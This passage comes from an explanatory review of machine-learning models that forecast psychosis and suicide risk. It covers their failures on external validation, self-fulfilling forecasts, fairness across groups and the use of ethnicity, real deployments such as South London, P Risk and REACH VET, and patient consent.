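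The two sides then ran the test together in *Predicting conversion to psychosis using machine learning* (Smucny, Cannon and colleagues, 2025). They rebuilt the models using NAPLS-3 data and tested them on 596 people from NAPLS-2, 84 of whom had developed psychosis. The table gives the AUC of five of the eight algorithms. Nearest neighbours classifies a person according to the most similar people in the training data, and naive Bayes weighs each predictor separately.

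| Algorithm | Tested on NAPLS-3 | Tested on NAPLS-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Single decision tree | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.66 |

The random forest's sensitivity fell from 79% to 41%, so it missed about 50 of the 84 future cases, and only 28% of the people it flagged developed psychosis. The simple methods' performance hardly changed. This was an easy external test, because the same research network ran both studies and used mostly the same measures. Smucny and colleagues attribute the random forest's decline to overfitting, the small number of cases, and differences between the two groups on most of the predictors.

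A small sample is much less of a problem for a simple model. The NAPLS-2 calculator did not include combinations of predictors and had about ten cases per predictor. But Cannon also reports sensitivity and specificity above 90% for a version that adds the change in one symptom over the first two months. He acknowledges that this result needs testing on outside data, and after the random forest's result it would be unwise to rely on it before then.

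The evidence for brain-scan models is weaker. *Structural and Functional Neuroimaging Biomarkers as Predictors of Psychosis Conversion* describes classifiers with accuracies of 80 to 91%, built from samples of 19 to 274 people at clinical high risk of psychosis. Some used more than 100 measurements per person studied, and some more than 1,000. Researchers had tested only one of these classifiers on an independent group.

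### Moving the NAPLS-2 calculator to Europe

A simple model can also fail in a new place because its cutoff doesn't suit the patients there. Koutsouleris, Worthington and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Generalizable and Transdiagnostic Tools for Psychosis Prediction*, applied the NAPLS-2 calculator to the 334 European patients in PRONIA, half of whom had recent depression instead of CHR. As in the American and Shanghai tests, they left out two of the calculator's inputs, trauma and stressful life events. The European patients were on average more than five years older than the North Americans and had milder suspiciousness and unusual thoughts. At its usual cutoff of 20% predicted risk, the calculator found only 10 of the 26 people who became psychotic.

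The team then adjusted the data. For each predictor, they measured the gap between the PRONIA average and the NAPLS-2 average and moved every PRONIA patient's score by that amount. If the Europeans' symptom scores were one point lower on average, for example, every European's score went up by one point. The published percentages imply these results:

| Patients | Future cases found | False positives |
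|---|---|---|
| All PRONIA patients, before adjustment | 10 of 26 | 33 of 308 |
| All PRONIA patients, after adjustment | 19 of 26 | 104 of 308 |
| Those who met NAPLS-2's entry criteria, before | 10 of 22 | 30 of 105 |
| Those who met NAPLS-2's entry criteria, after | 16 of 22 | 39 of 105 |

Among people like those in NAPLS-2, the adjustment clearly helped, finding six more cases while adding nine false positives. In the whole group, it found nine more cases but added 71 false positives, which is worthwhile only for a response with an action threshold below about 11%. Koutsouleris and colleagues count both results as improvements because they use balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. This measure gives cases and non-cases equal weight, although non-cases outnumbered cases by about 12 to 1 here.

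Models built on the whole PRONIA group, including the depressed patients, worked better on NAPLS-2 than models built only on PRONIA patients who met NAPLS-2's entry criteria, with an average balanced accuracy of 68% versus 57%. The whole group was larger and more varied, and either difference could explain the result.

A clinic can't make this adjustment for its first patient, because it needs its patients' averages. Koutsouleris and colleagues suggest a public library of patient groups. A new clinic would start with the averages from the group most like its own and replace them as its own data came in.

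Checking the probabilities takes much longer, because it requires waiting to see who becomes psychotic. Statisticians often want at least 100 cases. A clinic that took 50 new CHR patients a year, of whom 15% became psychotic, would need about 13 years to see that many, and its patients might change in that time, as they did in Melbourne in the 1990s. Clinics would therefore have to pool their results.

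### Treatment models that failed in new trials

*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known failure of this kind, in models built to predict which patients with schizophrenia would be in remission after four weeks in a drug trial. The data covered 1,513 patients and 217 predictors from five international trials.

The models' balanced accuracy averaged 0.72 on the patients used to build them, where 0.5 is chance. It fell to 0.60 in cross-validation and 0.54 in the other trials. Building a model on four trials and testing it on the fifth also gave 0.54, so more varied data did not help. All five trials were carefully run and used the same symptom scale, and ordinary clinics differ from one another far more than these trials did.

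Some later models have held up better in new patients. Coutts and colleagues built models on 594 people with long-standing schizophrenia and on 323 people in a first episode, then tested each set on the other group. For remission at three months, balanced accuracy in the other group fell from 69% to 63.5% for the model built on long-standing schizophrenia and rose from 62% to 66% for the first-episode model. But models that predicted whether symptoms would fall by a quarter did not transfer. The remission probabilities from the long-standing schizophrenia model were also off by an average of 23 percentage points in the first-episode group, so they would be a poor basis for a treatment threshold.

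It isn't clear why remission was predictable across these two groups but not across Chekroud's five trials, since both teams defined it by the same symptom levels. The longer follow-up may have helped.

*Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health* (Richter, Emden and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with five predictors estimated the severity of depression in nine outside groups, with correlations from 0.48 to 0.73. That is encouraging, but the model estimated current depression, which is easier than forecasting it. One of its predictors was also a rating of how well the person was functioning, which depression lowers. Forecasts have usually lost accuracy when tested on outside data. *Application of artificial intelligence and psychosocial functioning in psychosis* found four studies that ran such tests, and all four models did worse. One lost only 2.3 percentage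 points of accuracy, while another's balanced accuracy fell from 78.9% to 59.3%.

### Treatment during follow-up

Validation compares a forecast with the later outcome, which depends partly on what people did to prevent it. Suppose very suspicious patients have a 30% risk of psychosis if nobody treats them, and a clinic gives all of them a therapy that lowers the risk to 20%. A model built on the clinic's records will estimate their risk at 20%, and it will appear accurate in external validation at a clinic with the same policy. If a health service then uses the model to decide who needs therapy, these patients will look less urgent than they are, and any who go without therapy as a result will have a 30% risk.

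Researchers can try to account for treatment by estimating what patients' risk would have been without it. Leaving out treated patients doesn't solve the problem, because clinicians tend to treat the people who worry them most, and those who remain would be at unusually low risk. Estimating untreated risk requires good records of who received what, when and why, which most studies of psychosis risk don't have.

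### Forecasts that make themselves come true

Once a clinic starts using a model, its forecasts can change the outcomes. For example, a clinic might have 1,000 patients who all have the same 10% risk of psychosis. A model picks 200 of them at random and forecasts a 20% risk for them and 10% for everyone else. Staff tell the families of those 200 to take the patients out of school and keep their lives quiet, and the isolation doubles their risk to the forecast 20%.

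By the end of the forecast period, 40 of the 200 flagged patients and 80 of the other 800 have become psychotic, exactly the 20% and 10% that the model forecast. The model is perfectly calibrated, and its AUC of 0.58 is better than chance. But 20 people became ill only because the clinic acted on the forecasts.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose a model correctly identifies 200 patients as having a 20% risk, and therapy halves that risk. The table compares the two cases.

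| | Forecast for the 200 flagged patients | Cases if nobody had acted | Cases after the clinic acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless model, harmful response | 20% | 20 | 40 |
| Good model, helpful response | 20% | 40 | 20 |

In the second case, the flagged patients become psychotic at the same rate as everyone else, so the model appears useless. A clinic that judged models only by their accuracy in use would keep the harmful model and drop the helpful one.

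The doubling of risk is an invented figure and probably too large. A more likely distortion is that a doctor who has seen a flag will be quicker to record a diagnosis, which raises the PPV even though nobody's health has changed. The best protection is for someone who hasn't seen the flags to assess the outcomes.

Doukas and colleagues recommend holdout groups, with ethical safeguards, in which a health service does not act on the forecasts. Leaving some people out is defensible while nobody knows whether acting on the forecasts helps. But the groups would need to be large, because at the rate in the Kaiser records, a holdout group of 5,000 visits would include only about ten that led to a diagnosis.

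An impact trial would show the effects of both imaginary models. With the worthless model, the clinic's patients would have 120 cases instead of 100, and with the good model they would have 100 instead of 120. Real effects would be harder to detect. If flagged people had a 2.6% risk of psychosis and the response cut it by a third, a trial would need about 4,000 flagged people in each group. A trial could be much smaller if it measured how soon people who were already psychotic started treatment. Randomising clinics instead of patients would also be sensible, since a doctor who gets used to looking for signs of psychosis in flagged patients will probably look for them in others.

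### Do the errors fall on some groups more than others?

A model's average performance can hide complete failure for one group. The best model in *Machine learning for prediction of childhood mental health problems in social care* was good at recognising children without a mental health problem in every ethnic group, but it missed every Black child in the test who had one (a sensitivity of zero). This can happen when the data include only a few such children, but having so few would also be a reason not to use the model for Black children.

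In CHR research, the best evidence on unequal errors concerns education. In *Algorithmic fairness in precision psychiatry*, Şahin, Kambeitz-Ilankovic and colleagues (2024) tested 13 published models on the PRONIA patients. Of the 11 that forecast psychosis, seven produced more false positives among people with less education. Clinicians' forecasts were biased in the same direction, and the models were not significantly more biased. One likely reason for the models' bias is that many use tests of memory and mental speed, and people with less schooling tend to do worse on these whether or not they are becoming ill. Şahin and colleagues warn that people with less education could face more stigma, while people with more education could miss out on prevention.

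They examined gender and education but not ethnicity. Coutts and colleagues compared ethnic groups in their work on treatment. In people with long-standing schizophrenia, the balanced accuracy of their remission model was 69.5% for white patients and 66.7% for all other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between men (71.0%) and women (63.3%) was larger. The first-episode group was 96% white, so the team could not compare ethnic groups within it.

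Even with better data, a model can't be fair in every sense. *Ethical trade-offs in AI for mental health* gives the example of COMPAS, which American courts used to predict reoffending. It was twice as likely to wrongly flag a Black defendant as a white one, and criticism of this led researchers to develop many competing definitions of fairness. Suppose 20% of one group and 10% of another will develop psychosis, and a model has a sensitivity and specificity of 80% in both. A flag will be right 50% of the time in the first group but only 31% of the time in the second. If the clinic adjusts the cutoffs to make flags equally reliable, the error rates will differ between the groups.

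If a flag leads to a helpful conversation, missed cases matter most, so the model should have similar sensitivity in each group. False positives matter more when a flag leads to something burdensome.

### Should a model use ethnicity?

Several models use ethnicity as a predictor, including the older South London calculator, the Psychosis Polyrisk Score and the treatment models that Coutts and colleagues built. The main argument for including it is accuracy. If recorded rates of psychosis differ between ethnic groups for reasons the other predictors don't capture, a model without ethnicity will give probabilities that are too low for some groups and too high for others. The same cutoff for everyone would then miss more people in the groups with the highest rates, some of whom already reach care late, through emergency services or the police. Leaving ethnicity out may not remove its influence,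 since an address or words in the notes can indicate it.

The main argument against including ethnicity as a predictor is that the diagnoses themselves may be biased. *Review of factors resulting in systemic biases* describes evidence that clinicians in the United States are more likely to interpret symptoms as psychosis in Black patients than in white ones. Suppose 10% of two groups become psychotic, but doctors wrongly diagnose psychosis in another 5% of the second group. A model that uses ethnicity will predict a 15% risk for the second group. It will be well calibrated against the records, and external validation will not detect the error at any hospital where doctors make the same mistake.

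Ethnicity is also a crude substitute for things researchers could measure directly. The same review cites a study of 10,839 American children aged nine and ten. Black, Hispanic and multiracial children reported more psychotic-like experiences than white and Asian children, and discrimination partly explained the difference. The effect of discrimination, poverty or migration on risk will vary from place to place, so the weight a model gives ethnicity after training on data from South London may be wrong in Copenhagen. A patient who learns that her ethnicity raised her score may also reasonably stop trusting the clinic.

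The argument against using ethnicity in a model seems stronger when the response to a flag carries a real burden. A health service should record ethnicity to check the model's errors in each group, but it can do that without using ethnicity to calculate anyone's score. Adding ethnicity to a model would be reasonable if the version without it consistently underestimated a group's risk, independent interviewers had assessed the outcomes, and a flag led only to an offer of help.

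### Reporting standards

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is one of two sets of guidance that help readers judge a prediction study. It is a checklist of 27 items that researchers should report, including where the data came from, how they defined and assessed the outcome, how they chose the sample size and handled missing data, and enough detail about the model for someone else to use it. The checklist also covers performance in important subgroups, what the researchers did about fairness, whether they published a protocol, whether others can get the data and code, and how patients were involved.

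PROBAST+AI, from 2025, is a tool for judging whether to trust a study and whether it applies to the reader's own patients. It has separate questions for building a model and for testing one, and both sets cover participants, predictors, outcomes and analysis. For example, a reviewer asks whether enough people had the outcome, and whether those who determined it already knew the predictors. In studies of health-record models for psychosis, they usually did, because the psychiatrists who made the diagnoses had read the notes that the model uses.

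A study can follow TRIPOD+AI and still describe a poor model. Coutts and colleagues say theirs follows it, and they reported enough for readers to see that some of their models did not transfer and that the probabilities were often wrong.

### Is it screening?

Scoring the records of everyone who visits a doctor is a form of screening, because most of those people never asked about psychosis. The standard criteria for screening are still the ten that J. M. G. Wilson and Gunnar Jungner wrote for the World Health Organization in 1968. The table applies them to forecasting psychosis from primary care records.

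| Criterion | Does forecasting psychosis meet it? |
|---|---|
| The condition is an important health problem | Yes. Psychosis often begins in youth and can be disabling. |
| There is an accepted treatment | Yes for people who are already psychotic. No treatment reliably prevents psychosis. |
| Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available | Only in some places. Many areas have no CHR clinic, and a low cutoff could send a clinic far more people than it could see. |
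| There is a recognisable early stage | Partly. Most first episodes follow milder symptoms, but about a fifth may not, and most people with those symptoms never become psychotic. |
| There is a suitable test | No. Even at a strict cutoff, about 37 in 38 Kaiser flags were wrong. |
| The test is acceptable to the population | Unknown. Many CHR patients coped well with learning about their risk, but someone had already been concerned about them. |
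| Doctors understand how the condition develops | Partly. Average rates are known, but they differ widely between services, and doctors can't tell which individuals will become ill. |
| There is an agreed policy on whom to treat | Only for people who meet CHR criteria in an interview. A score alone is not enough under the English or European guidelines. |
| The cost is reasonable compared with other medical spending | Unlikely if flagged people go straight to therapy, at roughly 109 courses to prevent one case. A cheaper response might meet it. |
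| Finding cases is a continuing process | Yes in principle, since a program can score every visit, but someone has to keep checking its accuracy as patients and records change. |

The most serious failures are the lack of a preventive treatment and the weakness of the test, and a better algorithm could fix only the second. Models that use health records would meet more of the criteria if they were used to find people who are already psychotic and untreated, because effective treatment exists for these people and a specialist can confirm the diagnosis straight away. To evaluate this use, researchers would need to interview people soon after the model flags them and count how many were already ill.

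## What has happened when health services acted on such forecasts?

Only a few health services have acted on automated forecasts of psychosis, and so far there is no evidence that their patients did better as a result. The best documented attempt, in South London in 2018 and 2019, mainly tested whether clinicians would respond to alerts. Programmes that flag people at risk of suicide are larger and better studied. In the biggest one, recorded suicide attempts fell but deaths did not.

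### The South London calculator

The calculator uses five predictors from a patient's psychiatric record: age, gender, ethnicity, first diagnosis, and a term that lets the effect of age differ between men and women. Like the NAPLS-2 calculator, it is a proportional hazards regression. Oliver, Spada and colleagues (2021) give the weights in *Real-world implementation of precision psychiatry*, and diagnosis matters most. Other things being equal, a patient with an anxiety disorder has about a seventh of the rate of someone labelled at clinical high risk (CHR), and a patient with bipolar disorder has the same rate as the CHR patient. A patient with an acute and transient psychotic disorder, a psychosis that starts suddenly and usually clears up within a few months, has about three times the CHR rate.

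The calculator had passed an external test before anyone used it. Fusar-Poli, Oliver and colleagues (2019), in *Real World Implementation of a Transdiagnostic Risk Calculator for the Automatic Detection*, describe building it on 33,820 patients from two London boroughs and testing it on 54,716 from two others. Its C-index was 0.79 in that test and 0.73 on 13,702 patients at the Camden and Islington trust in north London.

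Oliver, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *Transdiagnostic individualized clinically-based risk calculator for the automatic detection of individuals at-risk*, applied the calculator to 2.4 million Americans with employer health insurance. The C-index was 0.68, down from 0.79 in London. The American records did not include ethnicity, so the team used the ethnic mix of each patient's area instead. Making the same substitution in the London data lowered the C-index only to 0.76, so most of the drop must have other causes.

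### From 3,722 patients to 39 referrals

From May 2018 to April 2019, a program ran the calculator every week on new patients of the South London and Maudsley trust. It flagged anyone whose predicted risk of developing psychosis within two years was at least 5%. The researchers emailed the patient's clinician, and telephoned if nobody replied. After talking to the researchers, the clinician decided whether to refer the patient for a CHR assessment, and only then asked the patient for permission to pass on contact details.

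| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Patients the program screened | 3,722 |
| Patients it flagged | 117 |
| Alerts the researchers sent | 115 |
| Clinicians who answered | 89 |
| Patients still eligible after exclusions | 71 |
| Patients whose clinicians referred them | 39 |

The study's main result was that 77% of clinicians responded, but this includes those who replied to turn down the referral, and only about a third of the alerts led to a referral. Only 33 clinicians answered the first email, and 30 answered only when someone phoned. Clinicians replied to 59% of emails that gave the patient's name and 38% of those that gave only an identification number. The response rate was 85% in the one borough where the team had publicised the study in advance and 74% elsewhere, but that difference could be due to chance.

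### Who were the flagged patients?

The study describes 88 of the flagged patients. It excludes those who had moved away, turned out to have a physical cause for their symptoms, or were ineligible for other reasons. The table compares the first diagnoses of these 88 patients with those of everyone screened.

| First diagnosis | Screened | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bipolar disorder | 99 | 62 |
| Acute and transient psychotic disorder | 46 | 22 |
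| Depression and other mood disorders | 1,076 | 3 |
| Personality disorder | 181 | 1 |
| Anxiety disorder | 1,198 | 0 |

Patients with bipolar disorder or acute psychotic disorder make up 4% of those screened and 95% of those flagged. Flagging everyone with either diagnosis could have produced nearly the same alerts without a calculator.

Few of these people were "not yet ill" in any ordinary sense. A quarter had already had a psychotic episode, and 70% had bipolar disorder, which can itself cause psychosis. Their average age was 39, well above the usual age at a CHR clinic. Psychiatrists already knew that brief psychosis often returns or becomes long-lasting. *Improving the Detection of Individuals at Clinical Risk for Psychosis* (Fusar-Poli, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019) gives a two-year risk of 50% for CHR patients who qualify through brief psychotic symptoms. The calculator would almost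 certainly not have flagged the 17-year-old with anxiety.

### What happened to them

Within six months, 9 of the 101 flagged patients whom the team could follow had developed a psychotic disorder (8.9%), compared with 38 of all 3,640 screened patients it could follow (1.0%). Flagged patients were therefore at much higher risk, but the calculator had not flagged 29 of the 38 patients who developed a disorder.

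Oliver and colleagues call the 5% threshold arbitrary. They chose it after asking clinicians what might be useful, and they do not recommend it for clinical use.

Flagged patients whose clinicians did not refer them seemed to be at no less risk than those who were referred. The estimated six-month risk was 14.7% for unreferred patients and 9.4% for referred patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But one of the published figures must be wrong. The study reports three cases among the 49 unreferred patients. Since 32 of them were still under observation at six months, an estimate of 14.7% requires at least six cases.

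Oliver and colleagues take the similar risks as a sign that clinicians need more training, since earlier studies found clinicians too optimistic about their patients. That may be right, but the most common reason for not referring someone was that the patient was acutely ill and needed intensive care, so many of these clinicians had probably recognised the danger and were already treating the patient.

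The study can't show whether the alerts helped anyone, because it had no comparison group of similar patients whose clinicians received no alert. Six months of follow-up on about 100 people would also have been far too little to detect a benefit. The team presented it as a feasibility study and said a larger trial of effectiveness was in preparation.

### P Risk in English general practice

P Risk is closer to the case of the 17-year-old because it works in general practice and assesses people with no recorded psychotic symptoms. It uses age, sex, ethnicity, local deprivation, smoking, prescriptions, the number of consultations, and visits about depression, anxiety, drug use or suicidal behaviour.

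Sullivan, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of a prognostic model to improve prediction of psychosis*, tested it on the records of about 1.6 million patients at 727 British practices. The C-index was 0.79, but psychosis was rare, and the PPV was low at every threshold. These are the results over six years:

| Predicted risk needed for a flag | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
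|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 84.8% | 68.4% | 0.57% |
| 1% | 65.9% | 86.6% | 1.04% |
| 1.5% | 51.0% | 92.6% | 1.46% |
| 2% | 41.7% | 95.4% | 1.91% |

The predictions were somewhat too high. Everyone in the last row had a predicted risk of at least 2%, so more than 2% of them would have developed psychosis if the predictions had been accurate. At the 1% threshold, the average practice would have had about 260 flagged patients, fewer than three of whom developed psychosis in the six years.

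The project's public summary, in the Health Research Authority's *A live implementation of P Risk_v1*, describes the tool as able to predict psychosis about 80% of the time. This is a misreading of the C-index, and The Mental Elf made the same mistake with the newer London model. At the 1% threshold, only about one flag in a hundred is correct.

Strelchuk, Sullivan and colleagues showed a prototype of P Risk, a tool for predicting the risk of psychosis, to 10 GPs, 6 clinicians from early intervention teams (the NHS services for first episodes of psychosis) and 13 patients (*Predicting risk of psychosis in primary care*, 2025). When a GP enters a code for a problem such as depression, the tool calculates a score and, if it is high, prompts the GP to ask about psychotic symptoms.

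Most of those interviewed liked the idea, but the clinicians doubted the data. One GP seldom recorded "social isolation", was not sure of ever having recorded "bizarre behaviour", and had not known there was a code for problems with everyday functioning. Another said that an extra minute for each of ten thousand patients a year, about 167 hours in total, would be hard to find.

The bigger worry was whether services could treat the people referred. English guidelines recommend referring people at risk to early intervention teams, but only about half of the teams have funding to treat them. One specialist thought a wave of referrals might help secure that funding. Another feared that her team would be sent "a really vast number of people" because of common problems such as poor sleep. Patients mostly thought the tool was worthwhile only if the services behind it were properly funded.

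The research has moved slowly. The team first planned to run P Risk on about a million patients' past records, and ISRCTN's *The feasibility and implementation of the Psychosis Risk Prediction Algorithm* (2024) shows that the end date slipped from February 2024 to March 2026. A live version is now installed at 18 surgeries in Bristol, London and Oxford. According to the NIHR Bristol Biomedical Research Centre's *Psychosis prediction in primary care*, the team was to collect data on its use and on the outcome of referrals until June 2026, and the project is still listed as ongoing. Those data should show how many referrals a flag produces and how many lead to treatment. They are unlikely to show whether P Risk improves patients' outcomes, because that would need a comparison group.

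Three other English trusts are piloting a tool called EPICare, according to MQ Mental Health's *A new tool aims to spot psychosis earlier in young people* (2026). The tool is meant to help staff recognise psychosis sooner, which is closer to detection than to forecasting.

### REACH VET and suicide among American veterans

Forecasts of suicide are only partly comparable with forecasts of psychosis. They concern an act in the next few weeks rather than an illness that may begin years later, and most of the people flagged are already in treatment. Staff can also offer immediate help, such as a safety plan, which is a written list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to call.

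The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for American military veterans, began its REACH VET programme in 2017. Each month a model scores every recent patient and flags the 0.1% at highest risk at each of 141 centres, about 6,000 people in all. A coordinator passes the names to the patients' clinicians, who are supposed to review each patient's care and get in touch.

McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* that staff took nearly two years to get used to the program. Clinicians reviewed the care of 46% of flagged patients in March 2017 and 88% by December 2018. The share of flagged patients staff reached rose from 32% to 61%.

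Measuring the effect was difficult because people enter the top 0.1% when things are going badly, and many would improve anyway. To account for this, the evaluators measured how much flagged patients changed from the six months before the flag to the six months after, and subtracted the change among patients just below the cutoff. They then ran the model on records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, and subtracted the corresponding difference in those years. The table shows the change in the share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt, in percentage points.

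| Period | Top 0.1% | Next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15, before the programme | −7 | −3 | −4 |
| 2017–18, during the programme | −10 | −4 | −6 |

The programme was therefore associated with a fall of about two percentage points. Adjusting for age and sex raised the estimate to five points, which is odd because the groups were similar in both, so the smaller figure seems safer. The groups' attempt rates were also already following slightly different trends before anyone was flagged. Flagged patients had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits too, but only 17% of those without a recent safety plan received a new one within six months.

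Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed a larger group for up to two years and found no significant difference in suicide at any point. At 24 months the suicide rate was 0.92 times the rate expected without the programme, with an interval from 0.68 to 1.24, which does not rule out a worthwhile benefit. Detecting a 10% difference over a year would take about 1.4 million patients. Dent and colleagues also suggest that the programme may do less for the people most likely to die, who tend to be older men using more lethal methods.

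The model's accuracy limits what the programme can achieve. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET*, applied the model to five months of 2018. An average of 179 patients a month died by suicide, and only 3 or 4 of them were among the 6,276 flagged. Even if the programme had prevented every death among flagged patients, about 98% of the suicides would still have happened. The model did better with attempts and deaths combined, flagging about 15% of the patients who attempted or died by suicide. About one in 19 flagged patients did so within 30 days.

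In 2025 the department introduced a new version that includes military sexual trauma and violence by a partner as risk factors and drops race and ethnicity, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). Government Executive (2025) reports that the change followed a news investigation into how much weight the old model gave to being a white man. *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes 650 predictors, up from 61. The evaluations of attempts and deaths covered the old version.

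### Pop-ups and icons at Vanderbilt

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee ran a randomised trial of two ways to alert clinicians to a patient's predicted suicide risk (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025, *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*). The trial took place in neurology clinics, which did not routinely ask about suicide although some neurological diseases raise the risk. A model scored each patient at check-in. If the predicted risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days was 2% or more, the computer randomly assigned the visit to either a window that interrupted the clinician's work or a note in the patient summary that the clinician could overlook.

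| | Pop-up window | Passive note |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Assessment documented in the notes | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The pop-up clearly worked better than the passive note. The note may have had no effect, since clinicians in the same clinics had documented an assessment at 8% of comparable visits the year before. Even with the pop-up, clinicians ignored or declined most alerts, and nearly half of those who decided to assess the patient did not record an assessment.

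No patient in either group had a recorded suicide attempt or recorded suicidal thoughts in the following 30 days. Walsh and colleagues point out that the trial was too small to measure an effect on attempts. The result is still surprising, because the average predicted risk was over 3%, which implies about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. The hospital may have missed some attempts that other hospitals treated, but probably not all of them. More likely, the predicted risks were much too high for neurology patients. One possible reason is that about one in five people in the model's training data had attempted suicide, a far higher share than in any clinic. *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* reports that the data included 3,250 people who had attempted suicide and 12,695 who had not.

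### Capacity and missed cases

The number of alerts a service can handle largely determines how many cases it misses.

| Model | Share flagged | Flagged people who had the outcome | Cases among people not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| South London calculator | 3% of patients | 8.9% within 6 months | 76% |
| P Risk at 1%, on past records | 14% of patients | 1.0% within 6 years | 34% |
| REACH VET, deaths only | 0.1% of patients | 0.05% within 30 days | 98% |

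REACH VET flags few enough patients at each centre for staff to work through the list, but nearly all the suicides happen among people who are not on it. P Risk catches most future cases at the 1% threshold, but a GP would have to question one in seven of the patients it scores. The forecasts are too weak for any threshold to catch most cases while keeping the list manageable.

Someone also has to follow up on the flags. REACH VET has paid coordinators, and in South London the researchers did the emailing and phoning. A clinic that bought only the software would have neither. *Exploring the Perspectives of Pediatric Health Care Providers, Youth Patients, and Caregivers* (Dayal, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews and a survey at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore. Staff there who treat children and young people worried that suicide flags would increase demand for mental health care,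 lead to coercive treatment and expose them to lawsuits. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may refer every flagged patient, which would fill the specialist clinics with false positives.

Clinicians may also take the absence of a flag as reassurance. In South London, the researchers recommended no further assessment for anyone below the threshold, including 29 of the 38 people who became psychotic. This advice probably did little harm in the study, because most clinicians knew of the calculator only if they received an alert. In routine use they would know that the program had scored everyone, and a doctor worried about an unflagged patient might decide against further assessment.

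## What should people agree to, and what should they be told?

People should be able to decide separately whether developers may use their records to build a model, whether a program may score them, whether they hear the result, and whether anyone acts on it. The 17-year-old with the flag might let researchers use her notes but not want a psychosis score. The table lists what she would need to know for each decision.

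| Decision | What she needs to know first | If she says no |
|---|---|---|
| Use of her records to build or improve a model | Who will see them, and whether they carry her name | The developers leave her records out |
| Scoring | What the program looks for, how often its flags are wrong, and who sees the score | The program skips her |
| Hearing the result | That it may be worrying, uncertain and of little practical use | Her doctor does not raise it with her |
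| Intervention | What it involves, how much it is likely to help, and what the alternatives are | She gets her usual care |

Developers can often build a model from records without names, but a score is useful only if somebody can trace it to a patient. The difference between building and using a model blurs when the model keeps learning from the patients it scores. Faith Wershba's Hastings Center essay, *Ethical Considerations for Using AI to Predict Suicide Risk*, treats this continued learning as quality improvement, which needs no consent, as long as a hospital is improving the model for its own use. If other health systems will use the model too, Wershba asks whether patients should be able to refuse.

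It is harder to separate hearing the result from accepting an intervention. The girl can't give meaningful consent to a CHR interview, or to therapy meant to prevent psychosis, unless she knows that someone thinks she may be at risk of psychosis. If she declines to hear the result, she also gives up most of what a forecast could lead to.

### What South London asked, and when

A health service can score patients' records and alert their clinicians before it asks the patients anything. In the South London study, Fusar-Poli and colleagues planned to build the system using records without names, a step that did not require consent. Once the study was running, the program scored identifiable records, and the researchers emailed the clinicians of the patients it flagged. If the contact details were wrong, Oliver and colleagues emailed the last clinician on the record or the patient's GP. A GP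 could therefore learn about the flag before the patient did.

Patients had no say until a clinician who had decided to refer them asked for permission to pass on their contact details. If they agreed, the researchers asked for consent to an interview. Clinicians referred 39 of the 3,722 people the program had scored, and the study records one patient who declined to take part. Others may have refused too, but clinicians probably asked only 1 or 2% of the people scored for any permission.

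The protocol has no step for patients to refuse a score or say whether they want to hear about it. The other 78 flagged patients continued their usual care, and the protocol did not require anyone to tell them about their scores.

An ethics committee and the trust's Caldicott Guardian, the senior person responsible for keeping patients' information confidential, approved the study's use of identifiable records. The team also consulted service users at the OASIS clinic and a national advisory group of young people, who supported the approach and asked the team to stress that taking part would not affect anyone's care. Consulting a few patients helps find objections, but it doesn't give the rest a chance to refuse.

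The procedure was also less intrusive for these patients than it would be for the 17-year-old, who sees her family doctor about anxiety and has no reason to expect a conversation about psychosis. Nearly all the flagged patients had bipolar disorder or had already had a brief psychosis, so such a conversation would hardly have surprised them.

### Opt-in, opt-out or no consent

With opt-in, a service scores only the people who have agreed. With opt-out, it tells patients about the scoring and scores everyone who doesn't refuse. A service can also score everyone without asking.

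The best argument for opt-in is that the patient has little to gain from a forecast. No treatment reliably prevents psychosis, and nearly all of the Kaiser model's flags are wrong. When the benefit is this doubtful, the patient should decide whether it is worth the chance of bad news. Someone who has opted in will also be less shocked by a result.

Wershba objects that opt-in would miss people at risk who have never heard of the program or feel uneasy about monitoring. How much this matters depends on how good the forecasts are. At its strict cutoff, the Kaiser model produces 27 correct flags and 998 wrong ones per 100,000 visits. If a typical 30% of patients opted in, the service would miss about 19 of the correct flags and avoid about 700 of the wrong ones. Missing those 19 patients matters little while nobody knows how to prevent the illness. It would matter much more if most of them were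 already psychotic, because a specialist could treat them.

The best argument for opt-out is that most people who don't return a form have no objection and simply never read it. Opt-out gives them whatever benefit the program has, and anyone who objects can still refuse. But this works only if people know about the program. Wershba admits to signing data forms without fully understanding them, as many patients do. A service could phone a sample of its patients and ask whether they know that a program scores their records and how to stop it. If few of them do, the service is in effect scoring people without consent.

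The best argument for not asking people's permission is that clinicians already estimate risk without it. A psychiatrist reading a patient's notes before an appointment may consider whether the patient is becoming psychotic without first asking to do so. Family doctors also use risk tools for heart disease. Asking may also mean missing the people who most need help. Doukas and colleagues warn that withdrawn or disorganised patients may opt out of such tools. Suspicious people may also refuse, and suspiciousness is one of the strongest predictors of psychosis.

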